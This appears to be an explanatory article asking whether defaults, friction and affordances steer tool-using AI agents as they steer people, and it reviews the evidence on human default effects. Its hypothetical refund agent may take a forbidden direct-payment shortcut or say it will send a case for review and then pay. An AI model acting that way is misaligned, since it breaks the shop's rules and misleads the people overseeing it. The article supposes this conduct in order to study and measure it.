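# Do defaults and affordances steer tool-using AI agents the way they steer people?

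## What are defaults, friction and affordances, for a person and for an AI agent?

Defaults, friction and affordances are features of the setting in which someone makes a choice. A default is the option that takes effect unless the chooser picks another, such as the ringtone a manufacturer sets on a new phone, or the option labelled "standard". Friction is the extra steps, delay or trouble that an option involves, such as having to send a letter to cancel a magazine subscription. An affordance is an action that an object or interface makes possible for a given user, such as sitting on a chair. Designers also use the word for the cues that show the action.

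Psychologists, economists and designers developed the ideas of defaults, friction and affordances with people in mind. Defaults, for example, can shift people's choices a good deal. AI agents now make choices in similar settings. An agent here is a language model that works on a task over several steps by calling tools and reading their results. Its developer decides which tools it has, how they are described and how much effort each one takes to use. Researchers have begun testing whether these decisions steer agents the way they would steer people. Even if they do, the cause may not be the same.

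### Choice architecture and nudges

Choice architecture is the way options are arranged and presented, including their order, their labels, which ones are defaults and the steps each one requires. Thaler and Sunstein's *Nudge* (2008) popularized the term. It opens with an invented director of school food services who finds that rearranging the dishes changes what children eat. She cannot avoid this influence, because the food has to be in some order.

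Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as any aspect of choice architecture that predictably changes people's behaviour without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives. A nudge must also be easy and cheap to avoid. Putting fruit at eye level is a nudge, but banning junk food is not. Adding friction, such as by putting sweets in a more obscure place, makes an option harder to choose, and a footnote counts such a change as a nudge only if the extra effort is small. By that standard, a form that takes ten seconds to fill in could be a nudge, but not one that takes an afternoon.

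They also describe an imaginary creature, the Econ, who responds to incentives but ignores details such as the order of the options. A nudge is then a factor that influences humans but that an Econ would ignore. One way to study AI agents is to ask whether they choose as an Econ would. An agent acts like an Econ when it picks the cheaper of two equally good tools, but not when it picks the worse tool because it comes first in a list.

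*Choice Architecture* (Thaler, Sunstein and Balz, 2012) defines a default as what the chooser gets by doing nothing. Some default nearly always exists, because every choice needs a rule for what happens if the person does not choose. Usually nothing changes, but a lawnmower with a dead man's switch stops its blades when the user lets go. A designer can avoid setting a default only through required choice, as with an installer that leaves every box unticked and does not continue until the user ticks one.

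### How an agent works

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the mechanics for Codex, a coding agent from the AI company OpenAI. The software around the model (Bolin's word is "harness", and "scaffold" is another) runs a loop:

1. The scaffold assembles a prompt, the text that the model receives. It contains instructions, a list of tools and the user's request.
2. The model generates a response, which is either a message to the user or a tool call: the name of a tool, with values for its inputs.
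3. If the response is a tool call, the scaffold executes it and appends the result to the prompt.
4. The scaffold sends the longer prompt back to the model. The loop repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call.

The model only produces text, and the scaffold acts on it. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and each result is added to the prompt, which grows towards the limit of what the model can take in at once. Developers count this text in tokens, the word fragments that models process.

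A tool also reaches the model as text. Codex's basic tool is called "shell". It has a short description (it runs a command and returns the output) and inputs that include the command, a working directory and a time limit, of which only the command is required. *Seeing like an agent* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, says that the company's language model, Claude, "acts completely through tool calling". Such an agent can act only through the tools on its list, but a shell can run nearly any command, so that one tool may allow thousands of possible actions.

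### A refund agent

Refunds are a convenient and realistic example. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists refund approval among the tasks that suit agents, because it takes judgement and has exceptions. OpenAI also advises developers to rate each tool's risk by factors such as reversibility and financial impact, and to use the ratings to decide when an agent should pause for checks. BABL AI's summary of the guide, *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows*, lists large refunds among the decisions that an agent should pass to a human.

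Suppose a shop runs an agent with two tools for refunding customers. The review tool sends the case to a staff member, who approves or refuses it. The direct-payment tool pays at once. The agent's instructions require it to send any refund above $500 for review and not to pay it directly. For a $900 refund, the review tool is the permitted route and direct payment is a shortcut, meaning an available route that the rules forbid. Compliance means following the rule in action, so an agent that writes that it will send the case for review but then calls the payment tool has not complied.

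An input can have a default. Suppose each case reaches the agent with a payment-route field that the shop's software has already set to "direct". If the agent closes the case without changing the field, the money goes out. The Codex shell tool must have more ordinary defaults, since something has to happen when the model leaves out the time limit. Leaving out an optional input is about the closest an agent comes to doing nothing, because the model has to generate something at every turn of the loop, even if only a closing message. If an input is compulsory, the model has to supply a value, which is the equivalent of required choice for a person.

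Friction can come between a tool call and its result. Codex's prompt includes instructions on when to ask the user's permission before running a command, and each request adds a step and a wait. In the shop, the review tool could take three calls instead of one, require a written justification, or sometimes fail. Tool cost is the general term for the calls, tokens, waiting time, failures, or stated price that using a tool involves. Small decisions by the developer can change it a lot. In one example from Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents*, a tool's detailed response takes 206 tokens and its concise response 72. The company running the agent pays for those tokens, but it is far from obvious in what sense they are a cost to the model.

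The direct-payment tool is an affordance simply because the agent has it. If the shop never gives the agent that tool, the agent can't take the shortcut unless it can reach the payment system another way, such as through a shell.

### Two meanings of "affordance"

The perceptual psychologist James J. Gibson coined the word "affordance". In *The Theory of Affordances* (1979), he defined the affordances of an environment as what it offers the animal, for good or ill. They are relative to the animal. A flat, rigid surface at knee height affords sitting, but that height is lower for a child than for an adult. Affordances do not depend on what the animal wants or notices at the time. Where there is a postal service, a postbox affords letter-posting to any letter-writer, even one with no letter to post that day. People can therefore be wrong about affordances. Many infants will not crawl onto a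 sturdy sheet of glass over a drop, although it would hold them, and adults sometimes walk into closed glass doors.

Donald Norman brought the word "affordance" into design in 1988, and its meaning changed. In the essay *Affordances and Design*, Norman accepts part of the blame for the confusion and says he should have used the term "perceived affordance", because designers care more about what the user perceives than about what is true. Every pixel of a screen affords clicking, but the designer needs to know whether the user thinks that clicking in a given place will do something useful. Norman (2008), in *Signifiers, Not Affordances*, went further and told designers to forget affordances and provide signifiers. A signifier is any perceivable cue to what one can do or what is going on. It can be unintentional, as when a traveller runs onto an empty platform and infers that the train has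 left.

A door in one of Thaler's classrooms shows the difference between the two meanings. It opened outward but had large wooden handles of the kind people pull. Students leaving early pulled them, and according to Thaler and colleagues, most still did so after Thaler had pointed out the problem to the whole class. In Gibson's sense the door afforded leaving by a push, though its handles were a signifier for pulling.

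For an agent, whatever the shop's payment server will accept is an affordance in Gibson's sense, and the tool's name and description in the prompt are signifiers. These can mislead the agent if, for example, the description omits that the tool also pays amounts above $500 or, like the glass door, advertises a function that the server rejects. Anthropic leans towards Norman's sense when it writes that agents have distinct "affordances", meaning different ways of perceiving what they can do with a tool. The distinction between affordances and signifiers matters in experiments on agents because adding a tool changes what the agent can do, while rewriting a description changes only its information.

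### Nudges and hard limits

A hard permission limit makes an action impossible, while a nudge leaves it available but makes it less attractive or less obvious. Norman draws a similar distinction for screens between physical constraints, such as the cursor being unable to leave the display, and conventions that users had to learn, such as dragging a scroll bar downward to see what lies below.

A rule in the prompt, however strictly it is worded, is not a hard limit, because the model can still generate a call that breaks it. In Codex, one message in the prompt describes the sandbox, a set of restrictions on file access and network use, and separate software enforces those restrictions. Bolin notes that this sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, so tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own restrictions.

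For the refund agent, the possible changes run from one end to the other:

| Change to the software | What kind of change it is | Can the agent still pay $900 directly? |
|---|---|---|
| List the review tool first | Nudge | Yes |
| Ask for a one-line reason before any direct payment | Light friction, so still a nudge | Yes, with one more step |
| Make the agent wait an hour before any direct payment | Heavy friction, too costly for a nudge | Yes, eventually |
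| Deduct points from the agent's stated budget for each direct payment | Incentive | Yes, at a price |
| Have the payment server reject anything above $500 | Hard limit | No |

A hard limit is the safer choice when a shop can write the condition in code. But it reveals little about the agent, because the agent can't break it (counting rejected attempts would recover some of that information). Many rules are also hard to write in code. "Send anything suspicious for review" requires judgement in each case, so the designer has to rely much more on instructions and on how the options look.

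### Four reasons to keep a default

Observing that a person keeps a default does not tell us why. Thaler and colleagues mention laziness, fear and distraction, and add that people are more likely to keep a default that seems to be recommended. If a new employee stays in the firm's standard pension plan, for example, there are four main possible reasons.

- Implied endorsement means reading a default as a recommendation from whoever set it. The employee assumes that the firm picked a sensible plan.
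- Effort cost means keeping an option because switching takes work. The employee would prefer another plan, but not by enough to fill in the forms.
- Inertia means staying with the current state because no decision happens at all, through inattention or delay. The employee intends to look at the plans next month, every month.
- A reference point is the option that the chooser treats as already owned, so that leaving it feels like a loss (researchers also speak of endowment). The employee minds giving up the standard plan's guaranteed payout more than they would value another plan's faster growth.

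*Nudge* uses "inertia" more loosely, for the whole tendency to stay put. The narrow sense is more useful for finding causes, because the four reasons for keeping a default respond to different remedies. Halving the paperwork won't change the choice of an employee who keeps the default because she trusts the firm's judgement. Likewise, a developer who sees the refund agent leave "direct" in the route field knows that the agent kept the default, but not which of these reasons applies, or whether any of them does.

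### Measuring the size of an effect

Suppose the shop tests its agent on large refunds, 100 times with a slow review tool and 100 times with a fast one. The agent complies in 60 runs with the slow tool and in 75 with the fast one.

The simplest measure is the difference in percentage points, here 75 − 60 = 15. That is a 25 per cent rise in compliance, because 15 is a quarter of the starting figure of 60.

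An odds ratio instead compares odds, which are the number of runs where the agent complies divided by the number where it doesn't. The odds are 60/40 = 1.5 for the slow tool and 75/25 = 3 for the fast one, so the odds ratio is 3/1.5 = 2. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Odds ratios give more weight to changes near the ends of the scale. A rise from 80 to 95 is also 15 points, but the odds go from 4 to 19, a ratio of 4.75. If the agent complies in all 100 runs, calculating the odds means dividing by zero, which is a practical problem with software that may behave the same way every time.

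For numerical outcomes, such as the number of tool calls per case, researchers often use the standardised difference, or Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely results spread within a group. If the agent averages 12 calls per case in one condition and 10 in the other, with a standard deviation of 4 in both, d is (12 − 10)/4 = 0.5. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

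Reviews that pool many studies often convert the results to the effect size d. A common approximation is to multiply the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by 0.55. A rise in compliance from 60% to 75% then gives a d of about 0.38, while a rise from 80% to 95% gives about 0.86. The same 15-point increase can therefore count as a smallish effect or a large one, depending on the starting rate.

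## How strongly do defaults and friction move people?

Defaults can strongly influence people's choices, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the setting. In published studies of yes-or-no choices, an option is chosen about 27 percentage points more often on average when it is the default. Some studies find no effect or a reversal, and an effect on the first choice can fade later. Researchers have tested friction much less often.

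### Organ donation

In a famous 2003 study, the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state and to decide whether to be organ donors there. The default was not to donate for one group (opt-in) and to donate for another (opt-out). A third group had to choose without a default. The share who agreed to donate was 42% under opt-in, 82% under opt-out and 79% with no default. Changing the answer took one mouse click, so effort can hardly explain the gap.

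The third group, which chose with no default, consented at almost the same rate as the opt-out group. The opt-in default cut consent 37 points below that rate, so most of the apparent doubling under opt-out comes from opt-in lowering consent.

Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. In the four opt-in countries, the share of people registered as donors ran from 4% in Denmark to 28% in the Netherlands, despite more than 12 million letters from the Dutch government asking people to register. In the opt-out countries, the share who counted as consenting ran from 86% in Sweden to almost 100% in Austria.

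For opt-in countries, these percentages are the share of people who registered, while for opt-out countries they are the share who have not objected, including people who have never heard of the law. Neither measures donations. Collins, in *Does presuming you can take a person's organs save lives?*, complains that even the psychologist Daniel Kahneman misread the study, and quotes the researcher Dan Ariely describing the chart as one of "organ donations".

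The difference is far smaller for actual donations. After controlling for religion, education and transplant facilities, Johnson and Goldstein estimated 14.1 donors per million people under opt-in laws and 16.4 under opt-out laws, a rise of 16%. Another team, with more Eastern European countries in its data, estimated a rise of 56%. A registered donor may never donate, because relatives object, doctors hesitate to rely on a default or no patient matches. The review *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019) concludes that presumed consent is one factor among many, and stresses investment in the hospitals and staff needed for transplants.

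### Pension saving

The other classic result comes from a large American health-care and insurance company. Until April 1998, employees had to fill in a form or phone the administrator to join its pension plan, and choose a contribution rate and an investment fund. People hired after that date joined automatically, at 3% of pay in a low-risk fund, unless they opted out. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2000) found that 86% of these new employees were in the plan after 3 to 15 months, against 37% of the previous year's recruits at the same stage. The company had also shortened the waiting period for joining, but that seems to have mattered little, since two groups with different waiting periods had almost the same participation, about 49%.

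Employer matching had a weaker effect than automatic enrolment, which Madrian and Shea estimate raised participation across the whole workforce by about 25 percentage points. They cite a regression in which participation was 10 points higher at companies that added 50 cents to each dollar an employee saved, but the difference disappeared once the analysis allowed for lasting differences between companies. Someone responding only to incentives would have responded more to the match than to the default.

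The default also lowered some people's saving. Of the automatically enrolled participants, 76% contributed 3% of pay, a rate only 11% of earlier participants had chosen at the same stage. Many of them would otherwise have saved nothing, but Madrian and Shea estimated that about 12% of the new employees would have joined anyway and chosen a different rate. The average contribution among participants fell from 7.4% of pay to 4.4%. Multiplying each average by the participation rate gives roughly 2.7% of pay per employee before the change and 3.8% after it, so a 49-point rise in participation increased saving by only about one percentage point of pay.

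A later study, *For Better or for Worse* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2001), followed employees for longer and found that half of automatically enrolled participants still had both the default contribution rate and the default fund after three years. On average, higher participation raised wealth by about as much as the low default rate and cautious fund reduced it.

Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, then studied about 118,000 employees at nine firms that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in the contribution rate, or both. Extrapolating from the first year, as early studies invited readers to do, suggests that these policies raise saving by 2.6% of income. The full calculation gives 0.6%, which is 77% less. There are four main reasons:

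- Employees who had to sign up for themselves gradually caught up.
- Only 43% of employees in a wider sample of 21 plans accepted the first automatic increase, where earlier work had suggested about 85%.
- Many people left the firm before the employer's contributions fully belonged to them.
- People who left took out 42% of the balances in cash.

The default changed who enrolled, but it had a much smaller effect on the eventual outcome. A developer who looked only at an agent's first tool call, and not at how the task ended, could similarly overestimate a default's effect.

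### The average effect of a default

In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) pooled the studies they could find that compared opt-in and opt-out versions of a choice. The 58 datasets, from 35 articles, covered 73,675 people, more than half of them from a single trial with a German energy supplier.

The average effect of defaults was d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), which is medium to large by the usual rule of thumb. It fell slightly, to 0.63, after adjusting for similarity between results from the same article. In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no choice, defaults raised uptake by an average of 27 percentage points. Other meta-analyses found average effects of 0.23 for nudges towards healthy eating and 0.32 for telling households how their energy use compared with others'.

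The results varied widely. Of the 58, 46 were positive and statistically significant, 10 showed no significant effect and 2 were significantly negative. Heterogeneity, the share of variation between results due to real differences rather than chance, was 98%. In one study of parents deciding whether their sons should have the HPV vaccine, acceptance was lower when the default was to vaccinate (52%) than when the default was no vaccination (75%).

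Part of the variation was related to the type of choice. Defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases and seemingly smaller ones on environmental choices. Jachimowicz and colleagues suspect that people hold firmer views about the environment than about products, though they call this speculation. Their Behavioral Scientist article, *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, gives the example of search engines. Few people care much which one they use, and Google paid Mozilla and Apple billions of dollars in a single year to be the default in their browsers.

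The team also tested three of the four reasons for keeping a default: implied endorsement, the effort of switching and the reference point. Few studies had measured what participants were thinking, so two trained raters who were not authors judged from each study's design how much each reason was likely to influence participants. They scored endorsement and effort from 0 to 2, and the reference point as 0 or 1.

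| Reason for keeping the default | Change in d for each extra point on the rating |
|---|---|
| Implied endorsement | +0.32 |
| Reference point | +0.31 |
| Effort cost | −0.05 (not significant) |

The evidence is too weak to conclude that effort does not matter. The ratings are outsiders' guesses about what went on in participants' minds, and the raters agreed only moderately on endorsement and effort. The reference-point result also became borderline under a stricter statistical method. More importantly, as Jachimowicz and colleagues warn, the studies rarely varied how hard it was to opt out. Opting out was nearly always easy, so the studies can't show what happens when it is hard, as it is under some real policies. Chile, for example, first let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarised statement.

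Including all the ratings and study features in the model only reduced heterogeneity from 98% to 92%. Most of the variation remains unexplained. Experiments that change one mechanism at a time provide better evidence about causes.

### Publication bias

Journals tend to publish striking results more readily than null ones, so an average of published studies can be too high. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this bias and found the opposite, as eight studies with larger effects appeared to be missing. Correcting for them raised the average to 0.80. The researchers advise caution because such checks are unreliable when results vary this much.

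The problem looks more serious for nudges in general. Mertens and colleagues (*The effectiveness of nudging*, 2022) combined 447 effects from 212 publications and reported an average of d = 0.43, along with moderate publication bias. They calculated that the true average could be as low as 0.08 if the bias was severe.

*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data by averaging over several models of publication bias. The overall effect dropped from 0.43 to 0.04. The most relevant category is "structure" nudges, which include defaults, according to *How well do nudges work*. Their average effect dropped from 0.58 to 0.12, with a range of plausible values from 0 to 0.43, and the evidence was inconclusive about whether they had an effect. For nudges that only provide information, there was strong evidence that the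 average effect was zero.

In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) applied three other corrections and got average effects between −0.01 and 0.08. But they exempted defaults from their scepticism, citing Jachimowicz and colleagues. Szaszi and Higney's co-authors included Goldstein, who also co-wrote the organ donation study.

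The corrections are also open to dispute. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that two of them assume true effects spread symmetrically around their average. Under that assumption, an average near zero means that about half of all nudges backfire, yet 91% of the estimates in the data are positive. Both can be true only if researchers left many negative results unpublished. But perhaps most nudges have a small positive effect and a few have a large one, which would produce the same pattern with much less bias. The data alone cannot settle which account is right. A different method in the same analysis predicts that about 72% of the significant positive results would be significant again if the studies were repeated exactly.

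A simpler objection applies to all of these averages. Uri, Joe and Leif (2022) argue in *Meaningless Means #2* that meta-analyses of nudges include invalid tests and combine results that are not comparable. An average across plate sizes, reminder letters and pension defaults is not much help in predicting the effect of any one of them.

Government trials avoid much of the publication problem, because researchers can obtain all of them. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) collected 126 randomised trials by two large American "nudge units", covering 23 million people. The average nudge raised the rate of the desired behaviour by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a sample of academic papers. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication of academic studies, made worse by those studies' small samples. But the government teams mostly tested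 letters, emails and other messages, and hardly ever changed a default.

Defaults have held up better in this dispute than most nudges, but a new default will probably move people by less than 27 points, particularly where they have firm views. Environmental choices remain the weakest area. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, again found no average effect after correcting for publication bias.

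### Time to decide

A taxi passenger in a hurry may accept the suggested tip because there is no time to change it. White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, tested how much of the default effect comes from haste. Participants earned a 10-cent bonus and chose whether to donate it. The default was to donate for half of them and to keep the money for the rest. Some had two seconds to decide, and others had no time limit. The table shows the share who donated, pooled over all the team's experiments (2,359 decisions).

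| Time to decide | Default: donate | Default: keep the money | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two seconds | 78% | 33% | 45 points |
| Unlimited | 61% | 51% | 10 points |

In the largest experiment, which White and colleagues preregistered, the difference without a time limit was only 2 points (66% against 64%). People who knew about the two-second limit followed the default less than people who did not. White and colleagues suggest that the warning made people correct for the format's influence.

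Participants had only two seconds to click before the page moved on and the default applied. In one experiment, the average recorded time under this limit was 2 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.2, which suggests that many people ran out of time. Much of the 45-point difference may come from people who didn't answer in time. The 10-point difference is more informative about how a default affects people who make a choice.

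These results are harder to reconcile with the pension studies, where employees had months to opt out and mostly did not. The difference may be that participants in these experiments had the question in front of them, whereas a new employee can ignore the pension plan altogether, however much time they have. Only 10 cents was at stake in the experiments, so generalising to larger decisions is also risky. Two earlier studies, on light bulbs and hotel amenities, found that time made no difference to the default effect, although even their quicker participants took about 20 seconds or more.

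### Doctors' ordering software

Doctors who order drugs through software are perhaps the closest human equivalent of an agent choosing among tools. Many times a day, they pick from lists and fill in fields that may already contain a value, and they have a duty to choose correctly.

A hospital system in Pennsylvania changed its prescribing screen so that prescriptions went out for the cheaper generic equivalent unless the doctor ticked a box to insist on the brand-name drug. Patel, Day and colleagues (2016) reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that the share of generic prescriptions rose from 75% to 98%. Most doctors probably had little reason to resist, since the two versions have the same active ingredient.

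The number of pills to prescribe is more a matter of judgement. Chiu, Jean and colleagues (2018), in *JAMA Surgery*, studied a hospital network that cut the preset quantity for opioid painkillers after surgery from 30 pills to 12. The median prescription fell from 30 pills to 20. The share of prescriptions for exactly 30 pills fell from 40% to 13%, and the share for exactly 12 rose from 2% to 25%. The new default lowered the amount prescribed, even though most prescriptions didn't match it. The study compared prescriptions before and after the change, at a time when American doctors were already prescribing fewer opioids, so the default may not explain the whole drop.

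A randomised test gave a smaller figure. Montoy, Coralic and colleagues (2020), in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, varied the preset number of opioid tablets at two Californian emergency departments. Across 4,320 prescriptions, each extra tablet in the default added 0.19 tablets to the prescription.

The pattern fits the wider research on defaults. Doctors almost always keep the preset option when the alternatives are nearly interchangeable, but much less often when they have reasons to prefer something else. An agent choosing between two equivalent search tools is in the first situation, while the refund agent should be in the second because it has an explicit rule to follow.

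### Extra steps and layout

Opt-in and opt-out rules often differ in friction too. Joining the old pension plan took a form or a phone call and two decisions, while staying in the new one required no action. Choi and colleagues describe an economic model by Choukhmane that reproduces how employees join and leave such plans over time. In the model, this pattern results from a cost to the employee equivalent to $250 per switch, together with job turnover and the delay before employer contributions vest. A fairly modest obstacle may therefore keep people where they are for a long time.

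The clearest field evidence comes from experiments that remove steps. In one by Bettinger, Long and colleagues (2012, *Quarterly Journal of Economics*), staff at a tax-preparation company helped low-income families complete the long application form for American student aid, much of which they could fill in from the tax return they had just prepared. Among high-school seniors whose families got this help, 36% went on to complete two years of college, compared with 28% of those whose families did not. Other families received only an estimate of the aid they could get, and their children did no better than those whose families received nothing, even though thousands of dollars were at stake.

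Physical layout can also influence choices. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* cites a meta-analysis in which making healthy food easier to reach had a larger effect than nutrition labels or attractive displays. Portion size has a strong influence too, but its effect size can be misleading. In a cafeteria study that Replication Index examines, customers ate more on days with larger portions, and the reported effect on how much of the main dish they ate was d = 3.08. Many customers finished the dish, so the amounts varied little, and dividing by such a small standard deviation inflated d. For calories in the whole meal, d was about 0.80. Tests on an agent that behaves almost identically in every run could inflate d in the same way.

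Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016), in *JAMA*, tested a step much like asking the refund agent for a one-line reason before it pays directly. They studied how often 248 American clinicians prescribed antibiotics for respiratory infections that antibiotics do not help. In some practices, the software asked for a written justification, which then appeared in the patient's record. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 23% to 5% in those practices, but it also fell from 24% to 13% in practices without any of the trial's interventions, so the net effect was about 7 percentage points. Another version of the software suggested alternative treatments without asking for a reason, and its effect was not clearly different from zero. Writing a justification takes only a few seconds, but colleagues could read it later, so the clinicians may have been avoiding embarrassment more than effort.

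## Why do people stay with defaults?

People stay with defaults for several reasons, and the mix differs between decisions. Researchers separate these reasons by changing who set the default, how much work switching takes, whether people have to choose at all, or what people think about first.

### Implied endorsement

A default can work as advice if policymakers tend to pick the option they favour and other people realise this. *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein, 2006) tested both conditions. Some participants played policymakers choosing a state's organ donation rule, and those who favoured donation were more likely to make it the default. Other participants learned only which default the policymakers had chosen, and inferred the policymakers' attitudes from it.

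Following a default can be sensible if it carries information. McKenzie, Liersch and Sher argue in *Framing Effects, Default Effects, and Trust* that default effects are at least partly rational for this reason. For example, even a perfectly rational person would consider a default set by someone who knows more about pension funds.

Some defaults seem to signal a recommendation more strongly than others. In *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options*, a preregistered replication with 602 Americans, participants saw not enrolling people by default as closer to having no default than enrolling them by default. Tannenbaum, in *A Reasons-based Framework for Understanding Default Effects*, uses a similar difference to explain why people are especially likely to stay with automatic enrolment. But in Johnson and Goldstein's organ donation experiment, only the opt-in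 default moved consent far from the no-default rate. If people infer little from an opt-in rule about what policymakers want, endorsement cannot explain most of that shift.

Some of the best evidence for endorsement outside the laboratory comes from the company that Madrian and Shea studied. After it began enrolling new employees automatically, employees who were not subject to the default moved their own investments towards the default fund. Effort cannot explain this, because leaving their investments alone would have been easier. However, these employees did not move their contribution rates towards the default rate. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) suggests that workers know roughly how much they should save but are much less sure how to invest it. If so, endorsement would matter more when people know less about the decision.

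A default should also have less effect when people distrust whoever set it. Jachimowicz and colleagues, who used raters' judgements to link endorsement to larger default effects, cite *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions* (Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers, 2017) as evidence for this. But that study measured approval of nudges, not whether people kept a default. In one of its experiments, 355 Americans read about a law that encouraged automatic pension enrolment. Liberals rated automatic enrolment as less acceptable when told that the Bush administration enforced the law than when told that the Obama administration did, and conservatives did the reverse. When the description named no administration, political views made no reliable difference. Someone can disapprove of a default and still keep it, so these results don't show that distrust weakens defaults.

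Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2025) tested this more directly in the laboratory. Participants were more likely to accept a default when their interests matched those of the person who set it, and their own information about the decision also affected whether they accepted it. In a second experiment, participants followed defaults more often than equally informative advice. The information a default conveys therefore explains only part of its effect.

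Distrust might even reverse a default effect. Krijnen, Tannenbaum and Fox (2017) argue in *Choice architecture 2.0* that people facing a decision often assess the beliefs and intentions of whoever designed it. Such distrust could be why parents in the HPV study accepted the vaccine less often when vaccination was the default, though that study did not establish the reason.

### The effort of switching

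The simplest account of how effort keeps people with defaults is that they switch when the expected gain is worth the effort. By this rule, staying is often reasonable. Someone who slightly prefers another ringtone may be right not to spend five minutes looking for it.

It is harder to explain why people stay with the default in pensions. Suppose an employee earns $40,000 a year, and her firm adds 50 cents to each dollar she saves, up to 6% of her pay. The default is not to save, and joining the plan is a one-time task that takes 30 minutes.

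- **Gain:** Saving 6% of her pay means putting aside $2,400 a year, to which the firm adds $1,200. Over five years, the firm would add $6,000.
- **Cost:** She earns about $20 an hour, so half an hour of her time is worth about $10.

The first year's gain is 120 times the cost. Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, cite the same $1,200 figure, from the economist Stefano DellaVigna, and consider it implausible that the mechanics of switching could cost anyone that much. The employee may value the match at less than $1,200 because she needs the cash now or expects to leave the firm soon, but even at a tenth of its face value, it would be worth $120 a year. Choukhmane's model of pension saving matches what employees do only if each switch costs $250, which is 25 times the value of her half-hour, so that cost must include much more than the time it takes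 to fill in a form.

Blumenstock and colleagues ran an experiment in which switching took very little work. Afghanistan's largest mobile phone operator gave 949 employees a savings account linked to their salary. A lottery set each employee's default contribution at either 5% of their pay or nothing, and set the amount the company would add at 0%, 25% or 50% of whatever the employee saved over six months. Employees could change their contribution by telling the human resources department in person, by phone, by email or by text message. The table shows the share who were saving after two months.

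| Company match | Default: save nothing | Default: save 5% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 48% | 47 points |
| 25% | 27% | 71% | 44 points |
| 50% | 57% | 86% | 29 points |

Across all employees, the default raised participation by 40 percentage points, which Blumenstock and colleagues equate to the effect of a 50% match. The largest match reduced the default effect to 29 points, as the switching rule predicts, but did not eliminate it. Some employees who saved nothing probably could not afford to save, but the lottery made the groups comparable, so ability to save cannot explain the difference in participation between the two defaults.

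The lottery also makes endorsement an unlikely explanation, because the company told employees that chance had set their default. Of the employees who started with a default contribution of zero and chose to save, most chose the maximum of 10%, and hardly anyone picked the 5% that the company had set for their colleagues. The experiment does not completely rule out endorsement or friction. In the final survey, a quarter of respondents doubted that the company had assigned the matches at random or were unsure. In an earlier survey, up to 30% did not know that they could change their contribution by phoning human resources.

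### Inattention and procrastination

Inertia can come from forgetting about a choice or from putting it off. The Afghan study tested whether forgetting was the cause by texting some employees their current contribution and the number to call to change it. Only 6 of the 224 employees who got the texts switched, so forgetting seems to have played a small part, at least among those who had not already switched in the first weeks.

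Help with the decision worked better. Human resources staff offered randomly selected employees a phone consultation, which could include calculating how much they would have under different contribution rates. Of the 469 employees selected for the offer, 54 (12%) switched, and 47 of those 54 had asked for the calculation. This suggests that the hard part was thinking through the decision, which also takes effort. But employees chose whether to ask for the calculation, so those who already wanted to switch may have been more likely to ask. Most people who received a consultation still did not switch.

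Procrastination is a separate cause from the effort of switching, although it only arises when switching takes some effort. Procrastinators think switching is worth the effort but plan to do it later, whereas people deterred by effort alone have decided it isn't worth it.

Economists explain procrastination through present bias, which means giving extra weight to whatever happens now. In the model that Blumenstock and colleagues use, a person multiplies all later costs and benefits by a number β, which is below 1 for someone with present bias. If switching costs *c* and brings later benefits worth *v*, then:

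- switching today is worth β*v* − *c*, because the effort comes now and the benefits come later
- switching tomorrow seems to be worth β*v*′ − β*c*, where *v*′ is slightly less than *v* because of the day's delay.

Suppose the employee with the $1,200 match has a β of 0.7. Joining today takes effort she values at $10. If she waits until tomorrow, the effort feels like only $7 now, and the day of matching she loses, worth about $3.29, feels like $2.30. Waiting therefore seems to cost $9.30, less than the $10 of joining today, so she waits. She makes the same choice every day, and after a year she has lost $1,200 by avoiding a $10 task. With a β of 1, waiting would cost her $13.29, so she would join at once.

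This explains how a small cost can keep someone from a large gain. The employee compares the $10 only with the loss from waiting one more day, not with the full $1,200. She must also be naive about her own procrastination, because if she foresaw a year of delay, she would see that waiting wasn't worth it.

The Afghan data provide some evidence for this account. Blumenstock and colleagues measured each employee's β by offering choices between payments at different dates. Employees near the top of the range (β = 1.36) were 9 percentage points less likely to have kept the default than employees near the bottom (β = 0.67). One employee said he had meant to change his rate in each of the previous six months but had never found time to think it through. But β on its own accounted for only about 1% of the variation in who kept the default. Choices about money are also an imperfect measure of how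 people feel about effort.

A forced choice is a stronger test because nobody can put it off. Carroll and colleagues studied a large American financial company that, until late 1997, told new employees to return a form within 30 days saying whether they wanted to join the pension plan. Only about 5% failed to return it. The company then replaced the form with a phone line that employees could call to join, so those who did nothing stayed out of the plan. After three months, 69% of employees hired under the old system had joined, compared with 41% of those hired under the new one. The later group took 30 months to reach 69%.

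The deadline does not seem to have made people choose carelessly. Employees who had to choose by the deadline picked, on average, a savings rate similar to the one that comparable employees under the phone system reached after 30 months. So it is unlikely that most of the late joiners had been content not to save.

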